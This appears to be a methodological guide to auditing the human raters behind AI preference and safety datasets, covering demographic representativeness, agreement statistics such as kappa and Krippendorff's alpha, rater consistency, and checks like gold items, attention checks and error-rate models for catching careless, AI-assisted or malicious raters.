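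When Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a response with traditional values. Asking the model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They then used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. If the responses hardly differ, similar choices by two groups are poor evidence that the groups want the same thing, so an auditor should read a sample of the responses that raters compared.

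### Studies in which demographics explain little

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to predict how individual people would rate a text, using five datasets that included the 350-conversation part of DICES. For raters whose other answers were in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little, and adding an identifier for the person improved them much more. The small gain came mainly from raters with a unique combination of characteristics, which in effect identified them. For new raters, demographics made almost no difference.

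Maurer and colleagues reached a similar result for harmful language written by people rather than AI. In two of their four datasets, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself once they allowed for individual raters' habits. Earlier research on one of those two datasets had found effects, but it had not allowed for these habits. Some interactions between characteristics remained. For example, the gap between older and younger raters widened towards the political extremes, in opposite directions on the left and the right.

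They also split the 4,309 raters of another dataset into two random halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A replacement pool with the same demographic profile may therefore rate somewhat differently from the original.

A demographic audit is still worthwhile despite these findings, because predicting one person's rating is a different task from estimating an average. In the worked example, the best guess for someone aged 25 to 34 is "safe", and for anyone else either guess is right half the time. Guessing "safe" for everyone is therefore as accurate as using each rater's age, yet ignoring age moves the result by six points. Orlikowski and colleagues used a more sensitive score than plain accuracy, but it also measures guesses about individuals.

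The findings suggest that matching a pool on age and ethnicity is not enough to make it representative. In both halves of the split dataset, ratings depended on how strongly a rater valued protecting vulnerable people from harm. A pool could match the census exactly and still have skewed attitudes, for instance if the developer selected raters who agreed with its researchers. Where the subject is contested, the auditor should request data on raters' attitudes as well as their demographics, or survey a sample of the raters.

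### Does a diverse pool protect minorities?

One argument for a diverse pool is that raters choose a model for people who had no say. Kirk and colleagues tested this by drawing random groups from their American sample, letting each group pick its highest-rated model, and measuring how well that model suited others. Groups of 100 men tended to pick worse models for the population than groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample. Small groups also did worse than large ones. A diverse pool may also include people who have been harmed by a type of content and can recognise dangers that others overlook.

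Averaging over a diverse pool can still hide minorities' preferences. In the same experiment, groups of 100 white people picked models that scored higher with the population as a whole than the models representative groups picked, but non-white people were worse off. A developer who cared only about the average would have had a reason to leave minorities out of the pool.

Including them may not change the outcome either. If 80% of a representative pool prefer response A and 20% prefer B, a standard reward model that fits the data scores A higher for every user, including those who would prefer B. Likewise, in a pool that was 87% White and 13% Black, with the rates that Homan and colleagues observed, about 40% of raters would call the lynching conversation unsafe, so a majority vote would label it safe.

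There also isn't always a majority preference to follow. Kirk and colleagues found that even the most popular model among their American participants had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown beside three others.

Both arguments seem right, but they concern different decisions. Recruitment determines whether the data include a minority's view, though that view can still have no effect, depending on how the developer combines the ratings. An auditor should therefore ask for each group's result as well as the average, and for the rule the developer applies when they conflict.

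Such rules can also be triggered by chance. A developer might label an output unsafe whenever a majority of any one group says so. Suppose the groups don't really differ, each has 25 raters, and every rater has a 40% chance of calling a certain output unsafe. A given group would still produce a majority for "unsafe" about 15% of the time. With five groups, at least one would do so 57% of the time, and with thirty groups, more than 99% of the time. The rule needs larger groups or a higher threshold to protect minorities rather than react to noise.

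## How is agreement between raters measured, and what can it hide?

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same answer to the same item. Casper and colleagues wanted companies to disclose it, among other things. To measure it, a vendor gives some outputs, called overlap items, to two or more raters. Several measures can turn their answers into a single number, and agreement on the same ratings can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

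### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of overlap items on which two raters gave the same answer. It works for any rating with fixed categories, but it doesn't account for agreement by chance. Two raters who each called 94% of outputs safe without reading them would agree about 89% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. According to James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics, it applies when the same two raters sort the same items into categories:

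κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates p_e by multiplying the two raters' rates of using each category, then adding up the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs from a well-behaved model, and then 100 outputs from a model that misbehaves half the time:

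| | Well-behaved model | Badly behaved model |
|---|---|---|
| Both say safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both say unsafe | 2 | 46 |
| Only the first rater says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater says unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

For the well-behaved model, each rater says "safe" 94 times, so

p_e = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887

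κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. In the scenarios that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* examines, it becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60% of the items. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can fall below zero while agreement stays high. If the raters had agreed on "safe" 92 times and never on "unsafe", agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be −0.04.

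Safety ratings are often this lopsided. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports percent agreement beside the chance-corrected figures. Another option is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and depends less on how common each label is. AC1 is 0.91 for the well-behaved model.

The low kappa is still informative. At least one rater called 10 of those 100 outputs unsafe, and the two agreed on only 2 of the 10. If the ratings are meant to find unsafe outputs, these raters are doing it badly, and no one would notice from the 92% or the 0.91. An auditor should ask for the four counts as well as the statistic. The developer must also name the statistic, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

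### Scales, missing ratings and averages

Most vendors can't have the same two people rate everything. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that Cohen's kappa is simply the wrong statistic for a rotating pool. Fleiss' kappa works if every item gets the same number of ratings, whoever gives them. Krippendorff's alpha is more general still, because it allows any number of raters and missing ratings:

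α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. For categories, the disagreement between two ratings is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. For the well-behaved model above, alpha and kappa are both 0.29. For scores, larger gaps can count for more. On the NVIDIA dataset's scale from −3 to +3, if gaps are squared, ratings of −3 and −2 have a disagreement of 1, while ratings of −3 and +3 have a disagreement of 36. Alpha is therefore a sensible default for strength-of-preference ratings from a large pool.

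For scores on a fine scale, such as 0 to 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. There are several versions. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) uses this one:

ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) × MS_E)

MS_R measures variation between items, MS_E measures the variation left over after allowing for items and raters, and k is the number of raters.

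The consistency version of the intraclass correlation ignores constant differences in strictness. If one rater scores five outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the correlation is 1. The absolute agreement version, which counts the two-point gap against the raters, gives 0.56. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both, since a difference between the two results reveals systematic bias. The bias would do little harm if both people rated every output. If they rated different outputs, the model could learn to overvalue the ones the second rater scored.

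An ICC can also describe either one person's score or the average of several, and the average nearly always looks better. If one rater's reliability is 0.57, the standard formula for averaging three raters gives

3 × 0.57 / (1 + 2 × 0.57) ≈ 0.80.

That formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. A developer that trains on single ratings should report the lower figure.

### What an agreement report should contain

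Reports often lack even the basics. Caban examined 55 papers that evaluate AI agents and found no chance-corrected statistic in 26 of them. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field. A usable report on a rater pool would contain:

- the share of items that overlapped, and who selected them;
- the number of raters per item, and whether the same people rated throughout;
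- the name of the statistic, its 95% interval, and whether it describes single ratings or averages;
- separate results for each topic and language;
- whether the figures come from before or after adjudication, in which a further person decides disputed items;
- which raters the developer had already excluded, and why.

The interval matters because kappa can be very imprecise when one label is rare. With 100 overlap items, the usual large-sample formula gives an interval of −0.07 to 0.65 for the well-behaved model, so the raters might agree only by chance or might agree fairly well. For the badly behaved model, the interval is 0.73 to 0.95.

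Pooling topics can hide the fact that raters agree no more than chance within each topic. Suppose half the items concern weapons and half concern cookery. Each rater calls 95% of the weapons answers and 5% of the cookery answers unsafe, regardless of what each answer contains. Within each topic, kappa is zero. For the two topics together, agreement is 90.5% and kappa is 0.81, because the raters can tell weapons from cookery.

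Agreement figures are much less informative when they are calculated after adjudication or filtering. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes an earlier study of student writing in which pairs of raters had kappas of 0.10 to 0.51. The team behind that study then kept only sentences on which most raters agreed, settled the remaining disputes by discussion, and reported kappas of 0.35 to 0.67. The NVIDIA team's filter would have a similar effect. In the earlier example of −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, only 4 of the 10 possible pairs of raters agree on the winner, but after filtering all the remaining pairs agree.

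*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) comes close to what an auditor would want. For one rater's grade on a scale from 0 to 4, alpha was 0.571, with a 95% interval of 0.535 to 0.604. The ICC for the panel's average grade was 0.802. When raters picked the better of two answers, pairs of raters agreed 72.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421. For a label that raters applied in only 11.8% of cases, the paper gives both kappa (0.411) and AC1 (0.846). When the researchers left out one rater at a time, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no single rater was responsible for the result.

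Researchers have not settled on a pass mark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats a kappa above 0.6 as generally acceptable. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety and bias ratings, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system is deployed. James reviews work by researchers who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks. A pass mark of 0.80 on contested questions would also give developers a reason to recruit raters who think alike. It seems better for the developer to set a requirement for each task in advance, and for the auditor to check whether anyone changed it after the results came in.

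### The figures developers have published

Several of the best-known agreement figures come from early OpenAI papers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters hired through Scale AI picked the best of four texts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared pairs of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues reported agreement for both of InstructGPT's groups of raters. Anthropic's 2022 figure appears in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), whose own raters judged some of the same kind of data again.

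| Source | Who was compared | Agreement | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Researchers and raters, sentiment | 38% | 25% |
| Same | Researchers and raters, summaries | 46% | 25% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Raters with each other | 72% | 50% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who produced training data | 72.6 ± 1.5% | about 50% |
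| Same | Separate group, no training data | 77.3 ± 1.3% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers and raters | 63% | 50% |
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | New raters and the original labels | 59% | 50% |

If both answers are equally common, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. The conversion is rough for InstructGPT, whose raters ranked four to nine outputs at a time and could declare ties. If every comparison had a right answer and raters erred independently, the same agreement rate would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time and roughly one label in six was wrong.

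These percentages are low partly because the work is hard. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. After they discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion may have corrected mistakes, or some researchers may have given way to others. This increase is a good reason to ask whether raters worked alone before anyone measured their agreement.

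All but the last of these figures date from 2022 or earlier, when models were much weaker than they are now. As models improve, the two outputs in a comparison may be closer in quality, which would lower agreement even if the raters were just as good.

### Choosing raters because they agree

A developer can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgment by selecting raters who share an opinion. If 60% of applicants prefer the more cautious answer on a contested topic, two applicants chosen at random will agree 52% of the time. If the developer hires mostly people who share its researchers' preference for caution, so that 90% of raters prefer the cautious answer, agreement rises to 82%.

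OpenAI's selection of raters for InstructGPT could have inflated the measured agreement between them. Ouyang and colleagues looked for candidates who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank outputs, though these were soft cutoffs. A second group of raters, who took no screening test, agreed with each other more often (77.3%) than the screened group did (72.6%). The comparison gives no sign that selection inflated the published figure, but it can't rule that out, because the groups may have differed in size or rated material of different difficulty.

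The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, so the raters evidently had a lot in common. But the left-out group had passed the same screening as the others, so the test can't show how well the models would predict the choices of people OpenAI turned away.

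### Errors that raters share

Raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. In the summarization project, taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the raters had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, the majority would have matched the researchers about 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same items, either because those items were misleading or because the researchers had the unusual view.

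*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined all 91 conversations on which the majority of three human raters differed from the majority of three AI models. It found that the human raters were treating the categories as mutually exclusive. For example, they marked a conversation as financial harm but not as non-violent crime, although both applied. An agreement statistic would have counted each such case as a success. The standard was the researchers' own written definitions, so the result is good evidence that the raters misread an instruction, but not that they had poor judgment in general.

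Shared tastes can also hide errors. For *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to the PRISM study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original participants back to compare four models. Each additional 100 characters in a model's opening response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. People may have good reasons to like longer answers, but if they are mistaking length for quality, adding raters with the same habit will raise agreement and make the error harder to see.

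### Copied and AI-written answers

Raters can also agree because they copy each other or all ask the same chatbot. AI models already agree with one another more than people do on some tasks. In the study of written definitions, three leading models were unanimous more often than three human raters in all three categories tested.

Raters who submit a chatbot's verdicts as their own can have a surprisingly small effect on the overall agreement figure. Suppose honest raters agree 70% of the time with each other and with the chatbot. If a fifth of a large pool copies the chatbot, overall agreement rises only to about 71%, and if half the pool does, it rises to 77.5%. A table of agreement for each pair of raters would make the copying much easier to detect, because two people copying the same verdicts would match every time.

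AI-generated ratings can also match people's overall preferences while predicting individual preferences poorly. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the four models much as the real ones had. But when GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it picked that person's favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When it held the conversations itself, the figure was 32.3%. A developer who checked only the average would probably not notice these individual errors.

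### Real differences that look like noise

Low agreement can mean that people hold different values. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They deliberately included many borderline cases, and raters disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to high harm. Part of the disagreement was related to who the raters were, as the previous section describes. A developer who discarded every prompt with low agreement would lose most of the dataset's information about contested harms.

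An agreement statistic cannot separate lasting differences between raters from carelessness, but giving raters some items twice can help. If everyone shared one view and disagreed only through random slips, raters would match a colleague about as often as they matched their own earlier answers. If they match themselves 90% of the time and each other only 70% of the time, they differ in some stable way. They could differ in values, in skill or in how they read the instructions, and the auditor would have to ask some of them to find out which.

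### Asking the same rater twice

Within-rater consistency is how closely a person's answers match when they are shown the same item again. It is far from perfect even over a short period. In the PRISM follow-up, participants both scored and ranked four conversations, and they chose the same favourite both ways in 68.8% of trials. Broad views seem steadier over a longer period. Two years after writing down how they wanted AI to behave, 92% of participants agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences. But people may be inclined to endorse their own words, so asking them to write a new statement would provide stronger evidence.

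Ghafouri and colleagues make the fullest case for measuring raters' consistency before using their ratings. They propose four checks: show the rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two responses, and compare answers to related items. A rater's score on the first check is the share of repeated items they answer the same way, or within about 15 points on a 100-point scale.

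Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first check to the original PRISM data. Kirk and colleagues had linked each rating to a coded identity, so Ghafouri's team could look for people who had scored the same thing more than once. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the cases and had made one up on the spot in 14.

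These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the researchers looked only at pairs of scores that differed. Some of the changes may also be reasonable, since participants in PRISM saw up to four responses side by side, and a plain greeting might deserve a lower score beside three better ones.

To test the effect of rewording, the researchers used three pairs of prompts from PluriHarms that a single researcher had judged equivalent. The same person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize the reactor's power while suppressing its automatic shutdown. Some raters may have thought that maximizing power sounded less sinister, but a score of 0 for a request that involves suppressing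 a reactor's automatic shutdown is still hard to defend.

A developer can add repeats cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. But 20 repeats give only a coarse estimate of a person's consistency. If someone matches their earlier answer on 16 of 20, their true consistency could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. An estimate this coarse is enough to question someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary raters.

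Repeats can be used on matters of opinion, unlike gold items, which have a known correct answer. They don't catch a saboteur who rates consistently, or someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "long".

### Does removing inconsistent raters repair the data?

The figure of 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues give for flipped harm verdicts comes from PluriHarms. Nobody in that dataset rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers needed another measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

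inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

They interpreted a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. They then split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five people per prompt, counted each score above 50 as "harmful", and took the majority verdict.

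The paper's appendix reports that 17 of the 150 verdicts (about 11%) changed when the panels contained only the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they contained only the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two counts, although they come from opposite filters. Panels of five also disagree by chance on borderline prompts, so anyone repeating the analysis should also split the raters at random to see how many verdicts change without filtering by consistency.

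A larger concern is that the ratio can penalize careful raters. Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts of varying harmfulness, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose five prompts about children range from a parent's question about online safety to a request for grooming tactics. Someone who scores all five at 90 has a ratio of zero and counts as perfectly consistent. Someone who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and spreads their scores just as widely elsewhere, has a ratio near 1 and may be removed, even though they could easily be the better judge.

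This might explain why the more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, and why the correlation between the ratio and a rater's average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive. It is also possible that the ratio favours people who condemn whole subjects. Showing the same people the same prompts again would help settle the question, because discriminating raters would repeat their varied scores and unstable raters would not.

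Even with a sound measure, removing inconsistent ratings would make more sense in some cases than in others. If a person gives "Hi there!" scores of 10 and 100, dropping those scores loses no useful information about greetings. But another person scored a chatbot's noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. That answer can fairly be called balanced or evasive, and many users would be just as undecided. If a developer removes everyone who wavers, the remaining ratings will make the question look more settled than it is.

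Keeping these raters need not mislead the model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth training on. A reward model fitted to that person's choices would put the gap between the two responses' scores at ln(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 1.1. If the person always chose A, the gap would grow without limit and the reward model would become overconfident.

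Ghafouri and colleagues suggest excluding answers that reflect no preference, repairing confusing questions, and treating preferences formed on the spot with caution, rather than removing everyone who is inconsistent. They found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a vendor could not screen for it at recruitment. It is not yet known whether filtering produces a better reward model. The summarization team found that leaving out raters who often disagreed with the researchers did not help, though that is a different kind of inconsistency.

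A reasonable rule would be to remove inconsistent ratings where an item has a checkable answer, and to keep them on questions of value unless separate evidence shows that the rater was not reading. The developer should also calculate the labels with and without the filter. In PluriHarms, that would give an auditor 17 prompts to read, each of which counted as harmful or not depending on which raters were included.

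## Which checks catch careless, AI-assisted and malicious raters?

Inconsistency alone doesn't show whether a rater was careless, dishonest or undecided. Vendors therefore combine several checks, which are good at catching different things.

| Check | Catches best | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Guessing, lack of skill | Dishonesty on one rare topic |
| Attention checks | People who don't read | AI models, attentive saboteurs |
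| Repeated items | Guessing on matters of opinion | Fixed habits, consistent lying |
| Time and activity logs | Rushing, pasted text | Bad judgment at a normal pace |
| Second review | Clear mistakes | Carelessness on close calls |
| Comparing raters | People who disagree with everyone | Errors that raters share |
| Models of rater accuracy | Guessers, habitual liars | Selective lying, groups that answer alike |

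### Gold items

Gold items are items with known correct answers that the vendor mixes into ordinary work. If raters can't tell them from the other items, their scores on gold items reflect everyday effort, which an announced qualification test doesn't measure.

A short series of gold items is enough to expose guessing. Suppose a rater meets 20 two-choice gold items and must get at least 16 right. A guesser's chance of passing is

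(4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.6%,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. A rater who is right 95% of the time passes 99.7% of the time. Like a short qualification test, it is much less decisive for people in between: someone who is right 80% of the time passes on 63% of attempts.

A rater might be right 95% of the time except on one topic, where they always give the false answer. If that topic makes up 1% of items and the vendor draws gold items from the whole range of work, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of the 20 gold items is on that topic. A rater who gets one such item loses only one point for it. Overall, the rater passes 99.5% of the time, almost as often as an honest one.

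Adding more gold items of the same kind barely helps, since even 200 would include only about two on the topic. The vendor should write gold items for each sensitive topic and score them separately. With five items on the topic, an honest rater of the same ability gets at least three right 99.9% of the time, while the dishonest one gets none. In the earlier example of four raters who each judge 500 comparisons about drug doses, 20 gold items on that topic would add only 4% to each rater's work.

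Gold items, like screening tests, should be limited to questions where a specialist could defend the answer, because on matters of taste they would reward agreement with the vendor. They also lose their value once raters recognise them. An auditor should ask how many gold items each rater saw on each topic, and how often the vendor replaced them.

### Attention checks and the argument over AI respondents

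An attention check is an item that anyone who reads it will get right, such as an instruction to choose a named option. It catches people who click without reading, but a saboteur who reads carefully will pass.

An AI model can also pass attention checks. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI respondent built on OpenAI's o4-mini. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi. The AI respondent typed 17 every time, and seven of nine other models also gave the human answer.

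Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that this result is narrower than the title of Westwood's paper suggests. An agent's ability to complete a survey it is given does not show that it could keep an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and past behaviour. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody else can check the central claims. One of the five writers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

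A study that Prolific funded looked for such agents in real surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of 124 people. With only 124 people tested, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.4%, so the few responses flagged from the 12 companies might all have been human. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the study's claims because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

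The 16% is far below the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, but they counted people who used AI-written text in a survey, while Prolific looked for AI agents that completed the survey on their own. A paid rater who consults a chatbot is closer to the people Xu and Malkin counted.

The two sides disagree about how common AI respondents are, but they disagree much less about what models can do. In the Prolific study, chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure of quality. A review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, concludes that careful, coherent answers are no longer a reliable sign of good data. A vendor shouldn't treat a passed attention check as evidence that a person did the work.

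A rater who fails a check that AI could pass may still be using AI. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice comprehension question that the chatbots of the day could all answer. Of the suspected AI users, 67.4% answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. The researchers suspect that these participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. Preference comparisons also mostly involve clicking, so gold items may catch some AI users because they answer carelessly.

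### Time and activity logs

Auditors can use a log of rating times to catch raters who don't read the answers. Two answers of 600 words each take about five minutes to read, so someone who compares them in ten seconds has almost certainly not read them.

Speed is a poor sign of AI use, however. Suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study were slower than other participants, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though the difference could be due to chance. Switching between browser tabs was not a much better sign. A rule that flagged anyone who left the page at least once per open-ended question agreed with the researchers' main test for 80% of participants. A rule that flagged nobody would have agreed for 77%, because only 46 of the 199 participants were suspects.

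The most useful sign was that a participant repeatedly copied survey questions and also pasted in outside text. A single copy or paste meant little, because 31% of participants had done one or the other. This sign helps only where raters have to write something.

Preventing AI use can also make raters careless. When the researchers disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of AI use fell from 84% to 27.5%, though the second figure is a lower bound. But 29% of the responses were now very poor, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. Another 14% had no keystroke data, which had never been missing before. An auditor should ask about missing data as well as suspicious entries, although data can be missing for innocent technical reasons.

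### Second review or repeated items?

The usual quality check is a second review, in which an expert or senior rater re-rates a sample of a rater's work. This works well when the answers are clear, but when they aren't, an expert may disagree with a careful rater almost as often as with a careless one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with repeated items. In their model, a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. The chances of agreement are

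with the expert: (1 + c̄η) / 2

with oneself, on a repeated item: (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2.

Here c̄ measures how strongly, on average, the rater's and the expert's preferences agree. It is 1 when every choice is obvious to both and 0 when every choice is a toss-up. The term δ allows for careful people who sometimes change their minds.

Suppose that in every comparison there is one response that the rater and the expert each have a 70% chance of preferring. Then c̄ = 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who answers a fifth of the comparisons by coin toss agrees 56.4% of the time. If δ is 0.1, these two raters agree with themselves on repeated items 95% and 86% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take about 100 repeated items or about 10,000 expert reviews.

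Those figures assume that the expert counts only agreements. Liu and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the expert knows how people in general would split on each comparison. On three of four public datasets, the expert would still have to inspect 100 to 500 items per rater. That is 10% to 50% of the work of someone who completes 1,000 comparisons a week, so the company might as well pay the expert to do the rating. On the fourth dataset, where most choices were clear, the expert would have to inspect far fewer.

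Repeats have an advantage only if careless people answer at random. Repeats would miss a fixed habit, such as always picking the longer response. Second review is therefore the better choice where an answer can be checked. The reviewer should not see the original rating, because it is easy to approve a judgment that looks reasonable.

### Comparing raters with one another

Overlap items can't expose errors that raters share, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that shared working conditions may make errors correlated, which reduces the effective size of the sample. If ten raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the standard formula gives

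10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7,

so ten people provide about as much evidence as three who err independently.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, note that tools for detecting AI-written text are unsuitable for multiple-choice ratings. To catch raters who all consult the same chatbot, they instead check whether two people's answers are still related after allowing for what an AI model would have answered.

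For example, suppose that two honest raters and a chatbot are each right 80% of the time, independently, and that responses A and B are equally likely to be better. When the chatbot picks A, each honest rater also picks A 68% of the time. If the raters' answers were unrelated in these comparisons, both would pick A 46% of the time. They both do so 52% of the time, because both are judging the quality of the responses. Two people who copy the chatbot would both pick A every time, so they agree completely, but once the chatbot's answer is known, one person's answer gives no further information about the other's.

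Zhang and colleagues prove that their method works under certain conditions and report that it robustly detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced datasets. To use it, a developer would need items rated by more than one person and a chatbot's answers to at least some of those items.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often people make errors in patients' records when nobody knows the true answer. Their method also works for raters who sort outputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. It estimates the true labels and the raters' error rates together:

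1. Make a first guess at every label, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how common each label is and how often each rater gives each answer when a given label is true.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as weights, until the numbers stop changing.

For two labels, the second step has a simple formula, which *SkillAggregation* (2024) sets out. The rate at which a rater correctly says "unsafe" is

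Σ qb / Σ q,

where q is the current probability that an output is unsafe, b is 1 if the rater called it unsafe and 0 if not, and the sums cover the outputs the rater judged. If three outputs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the rater called the first and last unsafe, the estimate is (0.9 + 0.1) / 1.6 ≈ 63%.

A worked example from Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, illustrates the third step. Put in terms of safety, 20% of outputs are unsafe, and the raters have these rates:

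| Rater | Says "unsafe" when it is unsafe | Says "unsafe" when it is safe | Answer on this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Safe |

For each possible truth, multiply how common it is by the chance of the three answers:

unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

The probability that the output is unsafe is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three raters called it unsafe. The probability is low because unsafe outputs are rare, the first two raters often raise false alarms, and the third seldom misses a real problem.

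The estimated rates also show what kind of rater someone is. A rater who says "unsafe" 90% of the time, whatever the output contains, has no effect on the result because that 90% appears in both products and cancels. A rater who is too strict still provides useful information, since the model allows for the strictness. So does one who is always wrong, because reversing their answers gives the right ones. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't separate truth from lies if too many raters are adversarial. The data would look the same if the true labels were reversed and everyone were usually wrong instead of usually right, so the method has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

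According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the model also assumes that each rater's behaviour is constant and that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known. A rater who lies only on a topic that makes up 1% of items breaks the first assumption, but their estimated accuracy falls by only about one percentage point. Running the model separately for each topic would help if there are enough overlap items. Raters who copy the same chatbot break the second assumption. If three of five raters do this, the model will probably treat the chatbot's answers as the true labels and score the copiers as nearly perfect.

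The method also presumes that there is a truth to find. On a contested question, it would count a minority's honest preferences as errors.

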